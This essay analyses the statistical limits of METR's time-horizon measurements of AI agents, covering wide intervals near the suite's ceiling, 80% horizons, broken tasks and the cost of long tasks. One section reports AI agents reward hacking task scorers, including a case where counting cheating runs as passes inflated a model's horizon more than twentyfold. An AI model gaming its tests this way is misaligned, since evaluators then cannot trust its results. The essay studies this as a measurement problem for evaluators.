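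With four passes out of five, the time horizon could be anywhere from about 8 to 3,900 hours. With five passes, the success rate could be anywhere from 48% to 100%, so the time horizon is probably at least 18 hours, but the results set no upper limit. An agent with a time horizon of 320 hours would pass all five tasks about 74% of the time, and one with 1,280 hours would do so about 93% of the time. Five passes therefore barely distinguish the two agents, and any longer time horizon would fit the results slightly better.

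abstractapplic met the same problem at the other end of the scale when reanalysing METR's data with only the fully private tasks. GPT-2, GPT-3 and a version of GPT-3.5 had never passed one of those tasks, so they had no defined time horizon, and abstractapplic had to leave them out.

The range also depends heavily on the assumed curve. If the curve is as flat as Opus 4.6's (β ≈ 0.41), the same three passes in five are compatible with a time horizon anywhere from about one hour to 2,600 hours.

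METR runs each task six times. If the agent passed 18 of 30 runs and the runs were independent, the range at β = 0.69 would shrink to between 14 and 68 hours. But Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of a task usually have the same outcome, so 30 runs of five tasks give an evaluator little more information than five runs do. METR's suite has five tasks of 16 hours or more. For an agent with a time horizon near 20 hours, an evaluator would need about 35 unrelated tasks of that length to narrow the range to a factor of two in each direction.

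### What the shorter tasks contribute

METR's published intervals are much narrower than a hundredfold range because METR fits each curve to all 228 tasks. Results on tasks of one to eight hours largely determine how high the curve is and how steeply it falls. The curve then gives a 50% point even if few tasks are near it.

When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the estimate becomes very sensitive to small differences on the shorter ones. A logistic curve drawn through two points, Opus 4.6's 81% on one-hour tasks and 66% on four-hour tasks, reaches 50% at about 13 hours. Raising the four-hour rate to 70% would more than double that time horizon, to 28 hours, and lowering it to 62% would reduce it to eight. METR's real fit uses many more points and is steadier, but it extrapolates in the same way.

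The extrapolation assumes that success keeps falling along the same curve on longer tasks, and that those tasks differ from the short ones only in length. An agent that was good at four-hour tasks but had a weakness that appeared only in week-long projects would get the same estimate as an agent without it. METR acknowledged in its March post that, with no tasks over 30 hours, the data do not meaningfully constrain the long-task end of the curve. It added that modelling assumptions affect Opus 4.6's fit more than other models' fits, because Opus 4.6 was the closest to the limit of what the suite could measure.

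Some evidence suggests that the curve can be wrong for the longest tasks. According to one reader of METR's data, Opus 4.5 passed none of the original suite's tasks between 16 and 32 hours, although its curve implied a success rate of about 25%. The suite had very few such tasks, so this could easily be chance.

The March correction also shows how much the top of an interval can depend on the fitting method. It lowered the top of Opus 4.6's interval by a third, from nearly 98 hours (as the news site Aigazine reported) to 66 hours, but lowered the central estimate by only about a sixth.

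### How much one task can matter

A toy example shows what happens to the estimate as an agent fails fewer of the longest tasks. The suite has ten one-hour tasks, ten four-hour tasks, ten eight-hour tasks and five 20-hour tasks. The agent tries each task once and passes nine of the one-hour tasks, eight of the four-hour tasks and seven of the eight-hour tasks. The table gives its 50% time horizon for each possible result on the 20-hour tasks. The middle column uses METR's method of fitting h and β separately for each model, but without METR's weights. The right-hand column fixes β at 0.69.

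| 20-hour tasks passed | Time horizon with β fitted | Time horizon with β fixed at 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 12 hours | 13 hours |
| 2 of 5 | 17 hours | 15 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 35 hours | 18 hours |
| 4 of 5 | about 200 hours | 22 hours |
| 5 of 5 | about 50 million hours | 27 hours |

With a fitted slope, the third pass doubles the time horizon and the fourth multiplies it by almost six. Each extra pass on a long task raises and flattens the curve, and a nearly flat curve crosses 50% only at a very long task length. With a fixed slope, each pass adds only a few hours. Both columns use the same task results, and the right-hand column is steadier only because it assumes in advance how fast success falls off. METR has some reason to make that assumption, since a slope shared by all the models predicted hidden results best in its March tests.

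An extra pass on an easy task lowers the estimated time horizon. For an agent that passes two of the 20-hour tasks, passing all ten of the one-hour tasks instead of nine reduces the fitted time horizon from 17 hours to 14. METR saw the same effect on a larger scale when it changed Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes.

METR's suite has about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more as the toy suite, so a single task should matter less, but a handful can still matter a great deal. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. When METR used only the private tasks, most models' 50% time horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

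RE-Bench accounted for almost all of that drop. There were six public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass, four of them from RE-Bench:

| Public task | Opus 4.5's success rate | Opus 4.6's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing which of two things does worse (HCAST) | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 (HCAST) | 0% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning for a small chat model (RE-Bench) | 0% | 100% |
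| Code-contest inference in Rust (RE-Bench) | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment (RE-Bench) | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's input layer (RE-Bench) | 50% | 100% |

METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can affect a result. Another possible explanation was that Opus 4.6 had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Those tasks are about optimisation, which Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at. When METR used only the private tasks and also corrected for random error in the task lengths, its estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published one.

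That is still only just inside the published interval. METR concludes in its post that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of analysis, and that the intervals already account for it. This seems right, except for the longer tasks that the suite lacks.

### How the published intervals widened

The intervals METR published in January show where the additional long tasks helped. The table gives each model's estimate and interval on the two suites, and the top of the interval divided by the estimate. The Opus 4.6 row uses METR's corrected result from March, and the other rows predate the correction.

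| Model | Original suite (TH1) | Top ÷ estimate | Enlarged suite (TH1.1) | Top ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 to 94) | 1.7 | 60 min (32 to 106) | 1.8 |
| o3 | 94 min (48 to 165) | 1.8 | 121 min (74 to 201) | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68 to 281) | 2.0 | 214 min (117 to 480) | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110 to 1,268) | 4.4 | 320 min (170 to 729) | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | about 12 h (5 to 66) | 5.5 |

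More than doubling the number of long tasks barely changed the relative width of the intervals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5, which already had plenty of tasks above their time horizons. It roughly halved the relative width for Opus 4.5, as METR pointed out when it released the suite. But the next month's model had a wider interval than Opus 4.5 had even before the tasks were added. To keep its intervals from widening, METR would have to keep adding longer tasks about as fast as models improve.

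The intervals also become lopsided near the ceiling. For o3 on the original suite, the interval extends by a factor of about two in each direction. For Opus 4.6, it extends down by a factor of 2.4 and up by 5.5.

METR doubted the upper ends of these intervals. When it published the first Opus 4.5 result, it said that the suite had too few long tasks to put a confident upper bound on the model's time horizon. It also said that it would be surprised by a 50% time horizon of more than 20 hours, based on its experience with the model and the model's results elsewhere. That judgement is reasonable, but it relies on evidence from outside the time-horizon measurement, and it gets harder to make as models become less familiar.

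Mythos Preview has a narrower interval than Opus 4.6, even though it is the stronger model. One possible reason is that it made fewer careless mistakes on short tasks, which would make its curve steeper and its 50% point better defined. The interval's finite upper end suggests that the model still failed a fair number of tasks. If it had passed nearly all the long ones, many of METR's random resamples would have contained no failures to bring the curve down, and the upper end would have been hundreds or thousands of hours.

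### Estimates, trends and rankings

A suite can become useless for exact estimates but still show which of two models is better. People arguing about METR's wide intervals often fail to distinguish these uses.

In April 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong criticised METR's intervals as too wide and its chart as misleading because it cut off the top of the interval for Opus 4.6. The critics noted that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlapped substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. They blamed the shortage of long tasks. Opus 4.6 passed 94% of runs on tasks of roughly 16 minutes to an hour, so its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes added almost no information. They asked why METR had not simply paid for more long tasks.

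A METR researcher replied that the intervals were wide largely because of uncertainty about the task suite, so differences between models were generally still significant. The researcher thought presenting the uncertainty better would probably solve that problem. The researcher agreed with the critics about the long tasks, saying that Opus 4.6's true 50% time horizon was beyond what TH1.1 could accurately measure. METR was working on longer tasks, but money was not the only obstacle.

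The reply about significance is correct for most pairs of models. All the models attempt the same tasks, so if the suite happens to contain unusually easy ones, every model's time horizon comes out too long and the order stays the same. METR's published intervals don't show this, because METR resamples the tasks separately for each model. It would be fairer to draw one random set of tasks, calculate both models' time horizons from it, and record the ratio, then repeat this many times to get an interval for the ratio. Even so, METR advises in its January note against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

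Two models can be compared only while one passes tasks that the other fails. Opus 4.6, for example, did better than Opus 4.5 on five of the six public tasks above and no worse on the sixth. Even though METR picked tasks on which Opus 4.5 had room to improve, this is decent evidence that Opus 4.6 is better at this kind of work, but poor evidence of how much better. Once two models both pass every long task, only their failures on shorter tasks distinguish them.

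Time horizons can then rank the models in the wrong order, because the one with fewer slips may get the shorter time horizon. An evaluator ranking two models near the ceiling would therefore do better to compare their results task by task than to use their time horizons. A few failures on very short tasks can move the estimate by hours, even though these tasks add very little information about long ones. The critics understated the problem when they said that very short tasks added almost no information.

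The trend line is more robust if it covers enough time. Suppose time horizons double every seven months for five years, and the last measurement is wrong by a factor of two. The doubling time calculated from the first and last points would be between 6.3 and 7.9 months. If time horizons double every four months and the record covers only one year, the same error would give a doubling time between three and six months.

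METR's own results follow this pattern. According to METR, the doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days on both suites, although the calculation for the new suite had to reuse old results for the earliest models. For models released since 2024, changing the suite cut the estimated doubling time from 109 days to 89. *How to game the METR plot* made a related complaint about the original suite. In 2025 the best models' time horizons rose from one hour to four, and shash42 found only 14 tasks in that range, far too few to support the conclusions people were drawing about how soon AI would reach human level.

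According to the January note, the slope of the long-run trend was always more important than any one model's time horizon. A few unreliable points at the end don't change that slope much. But most of the interest in METR's chart in 2026 was in whether progress had recently sped up, and the answer depends on the models closest to the suite's ceiling. Results like "at least 16 hours" make that question harder to answer. Progress would seem to stop if METR plotted several successive models at 16 hours, but if it plotted their fitted values, one or two extra passes could make progress seem to speed up sharply.

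### Broken tasks and reward hacking

Some failures on long tasks come from flaws in the tasks rather than limits of the model. If the scoring program has a bug, or the instructions leave out something essential, every agent will fail. Suppose that two of the five 20-hour tasks in the toy suite are impossible, and an agent can do any long task that is possible. It passes three of the five, and the fitted time horizon is 35 hours. More runs won't reveal the problem, because the agent fails the broken tasks every time. The failures might even reassure an evaluator, since they give the interval an upper limit.

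Broken tasks matter more as models get better. If 5% of long tasks are broken, they account for a tenth of the failures of a model that fails half the long tasks, but half the failures of a model that fails only 10%. Any faults that METR missed when it cleaned up the suite in January 2026 are therefore likely to cause a growing share of the best models' failures.

Undetected reward hacking usually has the opposite effect, and can make the suite look saturated when the agent hasn't done the long tasks. A model that attempts the tasks as intended and fails some of them will then look less capable.

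Even when METR detects the hacks, it must decide how to count them. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes METR's 26 June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted the runs in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours when METR counted them as successes. The higher estimate is at least nine times the length of the longest task in TH1.1 and far outside the range that METR considers reliable.

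Neither figure is a good measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. A run in which the agent cheats doesn't show whether the agent could have done the task properly. If it could have, counting the run as a failure makes the model look weaker than it is, and the 11.3-hour figure looks safer than it is because it is below the 16-hour limit. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, but that takes time, and the agent may find another loophole.

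### Signs that a suite has reached its ceiling

An evaluator can check for most of these problems before publishing an estimate. The following are reasons for suspicion:

- The model fails only a few of the tasks longer than its estimated time horizon, or nearly all of those failures come from one or two task families.
- The interval extends beyond the longest task, as it did for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.
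- The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.
- Leaving out a handful of tasks changes the estimate a lot, as it did when METR dropped the public tasks for Opus 4.6.
- Other reasonable curves give very different answers, or never fall to 50%. When METR added random error to the task lengths, one flexible fit to Opus 4.6's results sometimes failed to reach 50% at all.
- The time horizon gets shorter when the evaluator changes failures on very easy tasks to passes.
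- All the strongest models fail the same long tasks. Someone should read those runs and check that the tasks can be done.
- The estimate depends mainly on how the evaluator scores suspected cheating.

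## Whether a stricter success rate restores the measurement

An evaluator who can't get longer tasks quickly could keep the existing ones and require a higher success rate. METR already publishes 80% time horizons, so this takes no extra work. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this worry a red herring in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argued that the ceiling exists only at an arbitrary success level of 50%, and that the same tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80% and even more at 95%. He also thinks the higher rates matter more, because unreliability is the main weakness of generative AI.

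Marcus is right about the headroom, because 80% time horizons lie at shorter task lengths, where METR has more tasks.

### Mythos Preview at 80%

The most exact figure for Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon on METR's chart is 3 hours 6 minutes, reported by Blockchain News. Figures in secondary accounts range from two or three hours to about four. gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End* (2026), an AI-generated article, puts it at three to four hours but dates the result to late May, although METR published it on 8 May.

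Anthropic described Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon as more than twice the next best model's. This fits METR's estimate of 1 hour 10 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview's time horizon exceeds by a factor of 2.7. The stricter rate therefore gives an estimate of the improvement over Opus 4.6, whereas METR's figures at 50% show only that Mythos Preview's time horizon is at least a third longer.

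### Why the 80% estimate is steadier

Only five tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or more, but about 115 take between four minutes and eight hours, so an 80% time horizon of three hours has many tasks on either side of it. Tasks near that length are not plentiful, though. METR's January note, written just before it enlarged the suite, described a shortage of tasks longer than two hours.

The toy suite from the previous section, which has 30 tasks of one to eight hours and five 20-hour tasks, shows how much the stricter success rate helps. Both time horizons in each row come from the same fitted curve.

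| 20-hour tasks passed | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 12 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 2 of 5 | 17 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 35 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 4 of 5 | about 200 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 5 of 5 | about 50 million hours | 30 hours |

Going from one pass to four multiplies the 50% time horizon by about 17 but lengthens the 80% time horizon by only a third. With five passes, the 80% figure fails too, because the agent has passed 83% of all the tasks and its curve is so flat that it crosses 80% beyond the longest task.

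The 80% time horizon is more sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If the agent still passes two of the 20-hour tasks but passes all ten of the one-hour tasks instead of nine, its 80% time horizon rises from 3.5 hours to 5.2, whereas its 50% time horizon falls even though the agent did better. METR saw the same effect in March, when it changed Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes. A good part of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 at 80% could therefore come from fewer careless mistakes on short tasks.

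METR did not design the 80% figure to be relied on this heavily. The January note calls it "kind of an afterthought" and says it is not fully independent of the 50% figure, because METR reads both off the same curve. The note recommends a more flexible curve for anyone who has a large enough suite and wants to measure higher success rates.

### Which failures set the figure

At a high success rate, the estimate depends on only a few failures. Suppose a suite has 30 tasks of about three hours and an agent passes 24 of them, which puts its 80% time horizon at three hours. If two of the six failures come from broken tasks, the agent has passed 24 of the 28 working tasks, or 86%. On the illustrative curve with β = 0.69, its 80% time horizon should then be 4.5 hours. If four of the failures come from broken tasks, it should be nine hours.

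Chance also makes the estimate imprecise. Even if all 30 tasks are sound, 24 passes are compatible with success rates from 61% to 92%, and so with 80% time horizons from about 1.2 to nine hours. This range is still much narrower than the hundredfold range from five 20-hour tasks.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, raised a different doubt in April 2026, shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he wrote that the 50% measurement had mostly saturated. He estimated that the best public models had an 80% time horizon of a bit over an hour, and guessed that the best models inside AI companies were a bit below two hours. But he expected "relatively niche tasks" to increasingly dominate the 80% figure, and these tasks have little to do with automating software engineering or AI research. He also thought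 that time horizons were becoming more sensitive to the choice of tasks.

Greenblatt's own estimates suggest that sensitivity could be large. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he estimated that on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, models' 50% time horizons were about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, and possibly more than 100 times longer. One reason he gave was that the tasks models still failed in METR's suite were not typical software engineering.

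Greenblatt thinks that real limits in ability cause most of the remaining failures, so an evaluator has no grounds for throwing out the niche tasks as broken. Dropping tasks because strong models fail them would also automatically lengthen every strong model's time horizon. If Greenblatt is right, the 80% figure is still a valid result for METR's mixture of tasks, but it may be a poor guide to the work people most want to know about. METR publishes raw data from its suite, so someone could list the few-hour tasks that the best models fail and count how many are niche.

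Greenblatt also uses the word "reliability" for these success rates but objects to it, because most of the variation is between tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian also found. Marcus's complaint about unreliability seems instead to be about whether a model gets the same task right every time. METR's repeated runs could help answer this if METR reported the share of tasks that a model passes every time.

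### Why METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon

The January note says that METR can't fit time horizons at a 99% success rate or above without a much larger and better suite, although a rate that high might give much more headroom than 80%. Some work needs that level of reliability. Where mistakes do serious harm and are hard to spot, the note says, a task may be worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

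Measuring at a 99% success rate would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, and METR's whole suite has 228. Simple probability also gives a figure of about 300. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 299 unrelated tasks without a failure, so completing fewer without a failure is weak evidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. The tasks need to be diverse because 300 similar ones could easily omit the kind that the agent would fail in real use.

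The tasks would also have to be very short, since models succeed 99% of the time only on very short tasks. METR says on its time horizons page that such tasks are harder to design and harder to time people on. The LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reported that Opus 4.6 succeeded only 98% of the time on tasks under four minutes, and the model's fitted curve crosses 99% at about 20 seconds.

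Finally, measuring a 99% time horizon requires that far fewer than 1% of the tasks have faulty scoring. Suppose that 2% of the tasks at every length are broken, so that no agent can pass them. A perfect agent would then score 98% on tasks of every length, from one minute to 16 hours. Its 99% time horizon would be zero, and so would every other model's. METR's logistic curve would still give a number, because it always reaches 99% at some short enough length, but that number would come from the curve's assumed shape.

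Broken tasks distort the measurement much less at lower success rates. If the same 2% of tasks are broken, an agent that passes 80% of all the tasks at some length has passed 81.6% of the sound ones. At β = 0.69, its true 80% time horizon is only 11% longer than the measured one. At a 95% success rate, the true horizon is 67% longer, so the extra headroom that Marcus sees there depends on the suite having very few broken tasks. Marcus himself points out that there are no data at 95% or 99%.

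### Calculating one time horizon from another

An evaluator could avoid measuring the higher rates if a simple rule connected them to the 50% time horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed such a rule. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in human time. This would happen if a long task were a chain of small steps, each with its own risk of failure, and one failure ruined the whole task. Success then declines like a radioactive material, and the 50% time horizon, h, is the half-life:

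p(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a one in four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting p(t) to 0.8 gives

80% time horizon = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32h

or about a third of the 50% time horizon. The table applies this rule to a 50% time horizon of exactly 16 hours, and compares it with a logistic curve that passes through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. It is only an illustration, since METR gave Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon as at least 16 hours.

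| Success rate | Time horizon with a constant failure rate | Time horizon on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 11 min |
| 95% | 1 h 11 min | 29 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4 min |

The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons is wider than Ord's rule predicts. The 50% time horizon was about four times the 80% one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about ten times for Opus 4.6. The Manifold prediction market question *Ratio of Claude Mythos METR 50% to 80% time horizon* puts the ratio at three to five for typical 2024 models. Mythos Preview's ratio is at least five.

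Ord's paper suggests one reason for a wider gap. Some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human time, and averaging over them flattens the curve of success rate against task length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half the tasks and 64 hours on the rest. For each kind of task, the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% time horizon. Across all the tasks, the 50% time horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% time horizon is about 2.7 hours, a ratio of 4.5.

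In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord largely gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton allowed the rate to change during a task and found that it fell for every model. Hamilton's values would make the 50% time horizon between six and seven times the 80% one. Agents may really become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, because the attempts that last longest without failing are mostly on easier tasks.

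Hamilton's curve and METR's logistic curve fit the results about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% time horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. Ord concludes that 99% time horizons are "deeply uncertain". Calculating them from results at a 50% success rate therefore can't replace the large, clean task suite that METR lacks.

Because the ratio changes, a model that leads at a 50% success rate may also not lead at 80%. Ord notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% time horizon when METR first tested it, but was only average at 80%. Someone who can easily check an agent's work and throw away the failures may care most about the 50% time horizon, while someone who has to depend on the work needs a higher rate.

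The 50% and 80% time horizons grew at almost the same pace in METR's original data, with doubling times of 212 and 213 days. METR expects higher success rates to show a similar trend. This makes the 80% time horizon a reasonable way to follow progress over several years. Over a few months, however, a change in the number of slips on easy tasks can look like a change in the pace of progress.

### What the stricter rate leaves unmeasured

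Measuring the time horizon at a higher success rate does little to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. A model that completes a harmful week-long project one time in five could still do great damage, especially if it can try repeatedly. To rule that out, an evaluator would want the 20% time horizon, which is longer than the 50% one and so even further beyond what the suite can measure.

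A stricter success rate also leaves the tasks as neat and self-contained as before. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI. Even at 80% success, the length of the tasks AI could handle there grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

METR's suite won't be able to measure 80% time horizons for long either. Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is less than two and a half doublings from 16 hours, where the suite runs short of tasks. If 80% time horizons double every three or four months, as 50% time horizons recently have, they will reach 16 hours within seven to ten months of Mythos Preview.

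## Building and timing tasks that take a person days or weeks

Raising the success rate at which it measures time horizons gains METR less than a year. To measure 50% time horizons above 16 hours, it needs longer tasks, and a few 40-hour ones would soon be too short. According to the January note, METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one to two years. Time horizons that double every three or four months grow roughly tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. To stay one to two years ahead of a model with a 16-hour time horizon, a suite therefore needs tasks of 160 to 1,600 hours. The longest would take one person 40 weeks of full-time work.

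In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher wrote in early 2026 that colleagues might struggle to create similar software tasks capable of measuring agents' true time horizons. By then, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game, jobs that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured time horizons would have suggested.

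### Work that people can't share out

METR wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody can trivially split into independent parts. Searching ten million words for a few facts would take one person a long time, but a hundred people could each search a hundredth of the text, so METR doesn't count it as a long task. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

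Most real projects fall somewhere in between. Suppose a project takes one person T hours, s of which have to be done in order, and n people can share the rest equally. They finish in

s + (T − s)/n hours

If a project takes one person 200 hours and 40 of those hours can't be divided among several people, ten people can finish it in 40 + 160/10 = 56 hours. METR's January note describes the time horizon as an amount of serial human labour, and by that standard the project is much shorter than 200 hours.

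Splitting also lets an agent retry the parts it gets wrong. Suppose a 200-hour project has ten separate 20-hour parts, each with a test that is easy to run. An agent with a 20-hour time horizon has a 50% chance on each part. With four independent tries, its chance of passing a given part rises to 94%, and its chance of finishing all ten is 52%. The 200-hour project is then about as hard for the agent as a single 20-hour task. In practice the gain would be smaller, because repeated runs of a task usually have the same outcome. Being able to retry parts may partly explain why agents did so well on browsers and compilers, which have many components that a program can test separately.

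### Instructions, scoring and public solutions

Someone with five weeks of work to do would normally ask questions along the way. METR's January note points out that most months-long work requires collaboration, whereas METR's tasks are all self-contained and involve no interaction with a person. According to the note, it is therefore unclear whether a three-year time horizon would mean that an AI can replace someone who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone.

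The designer of a self-contained five-week task has to decide in advance everything that a manager would otherwise decide later. This makes the task fairer and easier to score, but less like ordinary work of the same length.

A newcomer timed on a longer task also spends a smaller share of that time learning the code base. If learning it takes 15 hours, that is most of a 20-hour task but less than a tenth of a 200-hour one. An agent that reads code much faster than people do therefore has a much larger advantage on the shorter task. Its success rate could then fall faster between 20 and 200 hours than METR's curve predicts from shorter tasks.

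Longer tasks are also harder to score. An agent that works for longer has more chances to find a loophole, and one false pass on a very long task can change the estimate a lot. A designer can hide the final tests from the agent, check the result in several ways and have people read the runs, but each of these adds to the cost. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, METR has set the pass mark at a human level of performance. If nobody has done the 200 hours of work, METR has to guess both the pass mark and the task's length.

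Automatic scoring may also overstate the models' abilities. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and they could train on any task that a program can score. The January note says that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would essentially have to build tasks more realistic than the companies' own training environments, "which is hard".

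Finally, the solution shouldn't be public. This conflicts with the need for clear instructions and reliable scoring, because the long projects that are easiest to specify and test are often ones that somebody has already finished. A C compiler has a published language standard and plenty of existing tests, but a model has probably seen the code of open-source compilers in training. A private project avoids this problem, but METR then has to do more work to show that the project is possible. The only conclusive proof is a complete solution, which may cost as much as a human baseline. A successful baseline would therefore both time the task and show that it is possible, and a suite without baselines is more likely to contain impossible tasks that lower the best models' scores.

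### Timing a five-week task

METR has reportedly offered people $200 to $350 an hour. At those rates, one 200-hour attempt would cost $40,000 to $70,000 and take five working weeks. Three attempts on each of 20 such tasks would cost $2.4 to $4.2 million and take 12,000 hours, about six years of full-time work for one person.

This estimate assumes that every attempt succeeds. On the longer tasks in METR's original suite, often fewer than half did. If half of the 200-hour attempts failed, and only at the end, METR would need 120 attempts to get 60 successful ones, which would cost $4.8 to $8.4 million.

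Failed attempts can help estimate how long a task takes. The January note mentions survival analysis, a family of statistical methods that would treat a failure after 200 hours as evidence that the task takes more than 200 hours. Suppose one person finishes in 120 hours and two others give up at 200. METR's usual method counts only the success and records 120 hours. If people who are still working are equally likely to finish in any hour, the best estimate of the average time is instead the total hours worked divided by the number of successes, or (120 + 200 + 200)/1 = 520 hours.

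The second figure is right only if the other two would eventually have finished and did not give up for the unrelated reasons that led METR to exclude failures. The choice of figure rarely matters much on a 20-minute task, but here it changes the task length by a factor of more than four.

METR would also have to find experts willing to work for five weeks without AI help, so that their times measure unaided human work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's own researchers use AI, suggests that this could be difficult. OpenAI asked these researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

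The cost of a 200-hour human attempt looks small by the standards of the industry. According to the same report, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile used agents worth $23,000 a day at list prices in October 2026, so two or three days of that use cost as much as the human attempt. METR, a nonprofit that takes no cash from AI companies, has less to spend. In a January note, it called building and timing the original tasks "super expensive", although most of them took people eight hours or less.

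A cheaper option is a partial baseline, in which METR could stop everyone after 20 hours and extrapolate from how far they had got. This could underestimate the total, because later stages may take longer than early ones. If someone completes three of ten stages in 15 hours, the whole task would take 50 hours if the stages are equally long, but about 107 hours if each takes 20% longer than the one before. The second pattern seems more likely for the kind of task METR wants, in which each fix reveals new problems.

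Expert estimates take even less work. The table compares the three methods for one 200-hour task, assuming that each method uses three people and that each estimate takes four hours.

| Method | Hours paid for | Cost at $200 to $350 an hour | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attempts | 600 | $120,000 to $210,000 | People who would have taken longest give up and don't count |
| Attempts stopped after 20 hours | 60 | $12,000 to $21,000 | The rest of the task may go more slowly than the start |
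| Expert estimates | 12 | $2,400 to $4,200 | Experts may all be wrong in the same direction |

The expensive method, timing three people on each task, reduces random error less than one might expect. On METR's shorter tasks, a single baseline is usually accurate to within a factor of three and an estimate to within a factor of four. If errors on longer tasks are as large, and are independent and log-normal, they mostly cancel across a suite. METR would probably know the average length (the geometric mean) of 20 tasks to within a factor of 1.6 with a single estimate for each, and to within a factor of about 1.25 with three baselines for each.

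Errors that experts share don't cancel, however many tasks there are. If the experts all guess half the true length, every task will look half as long as it is. The sensible compromise is to time people on some of the tasks and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest. On the same assumptions, METR would need exact times for about ten tasks to detect a shared error of a factor of two.

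### The longer tasks of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues posted METR's results on longer tasks (TH2) as part of its evidence on whether public models could speed up AI research. According to accounts of the post, the longest task was 200 hours of human work, nearly seven times the previous maximum of 30, and METR had formal baselines for only three tasks.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, likewise reports that most human times in the new suite are estimates, and that METR acknowledges this as a limitation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's method as giving models tasks that people had also completed, which fits most of the older suite but can't be true of most of the new long tasks.

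The main result, which Faisal takes from the news site The Information, is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and accounts of METR's post give an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months for this estimate.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the 131 days METR had calculated on the previous suite for models released since 2023 and the 89 days for those released since 2024. The longer tasks therefore show no obvious break in the trend. The interval is still wide, ranging from about fivefold growth in a year (doubling every 4.9 months) to about fiftyfold (doubling every 2.1 months).

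A working week is about 40 hours, two and a half times the "at least 16 hours" METR gave for Mythos Preview. That ratio doesn't measure how much better GPT-6 Astra is, because the two figures come from different suites and 16 hours is only a minimum.

TH2 seems to have removed the most obvious fault in the May measurement. The longest task in the earlier suite was less than twice as long as Mythos Preview's 16-hour estimate. For a model with a 40-hour time horizon, a 200-hour task is five times as long as the horizon, which leaves more room for failures on long tasks to set an upper limit on the estimate.

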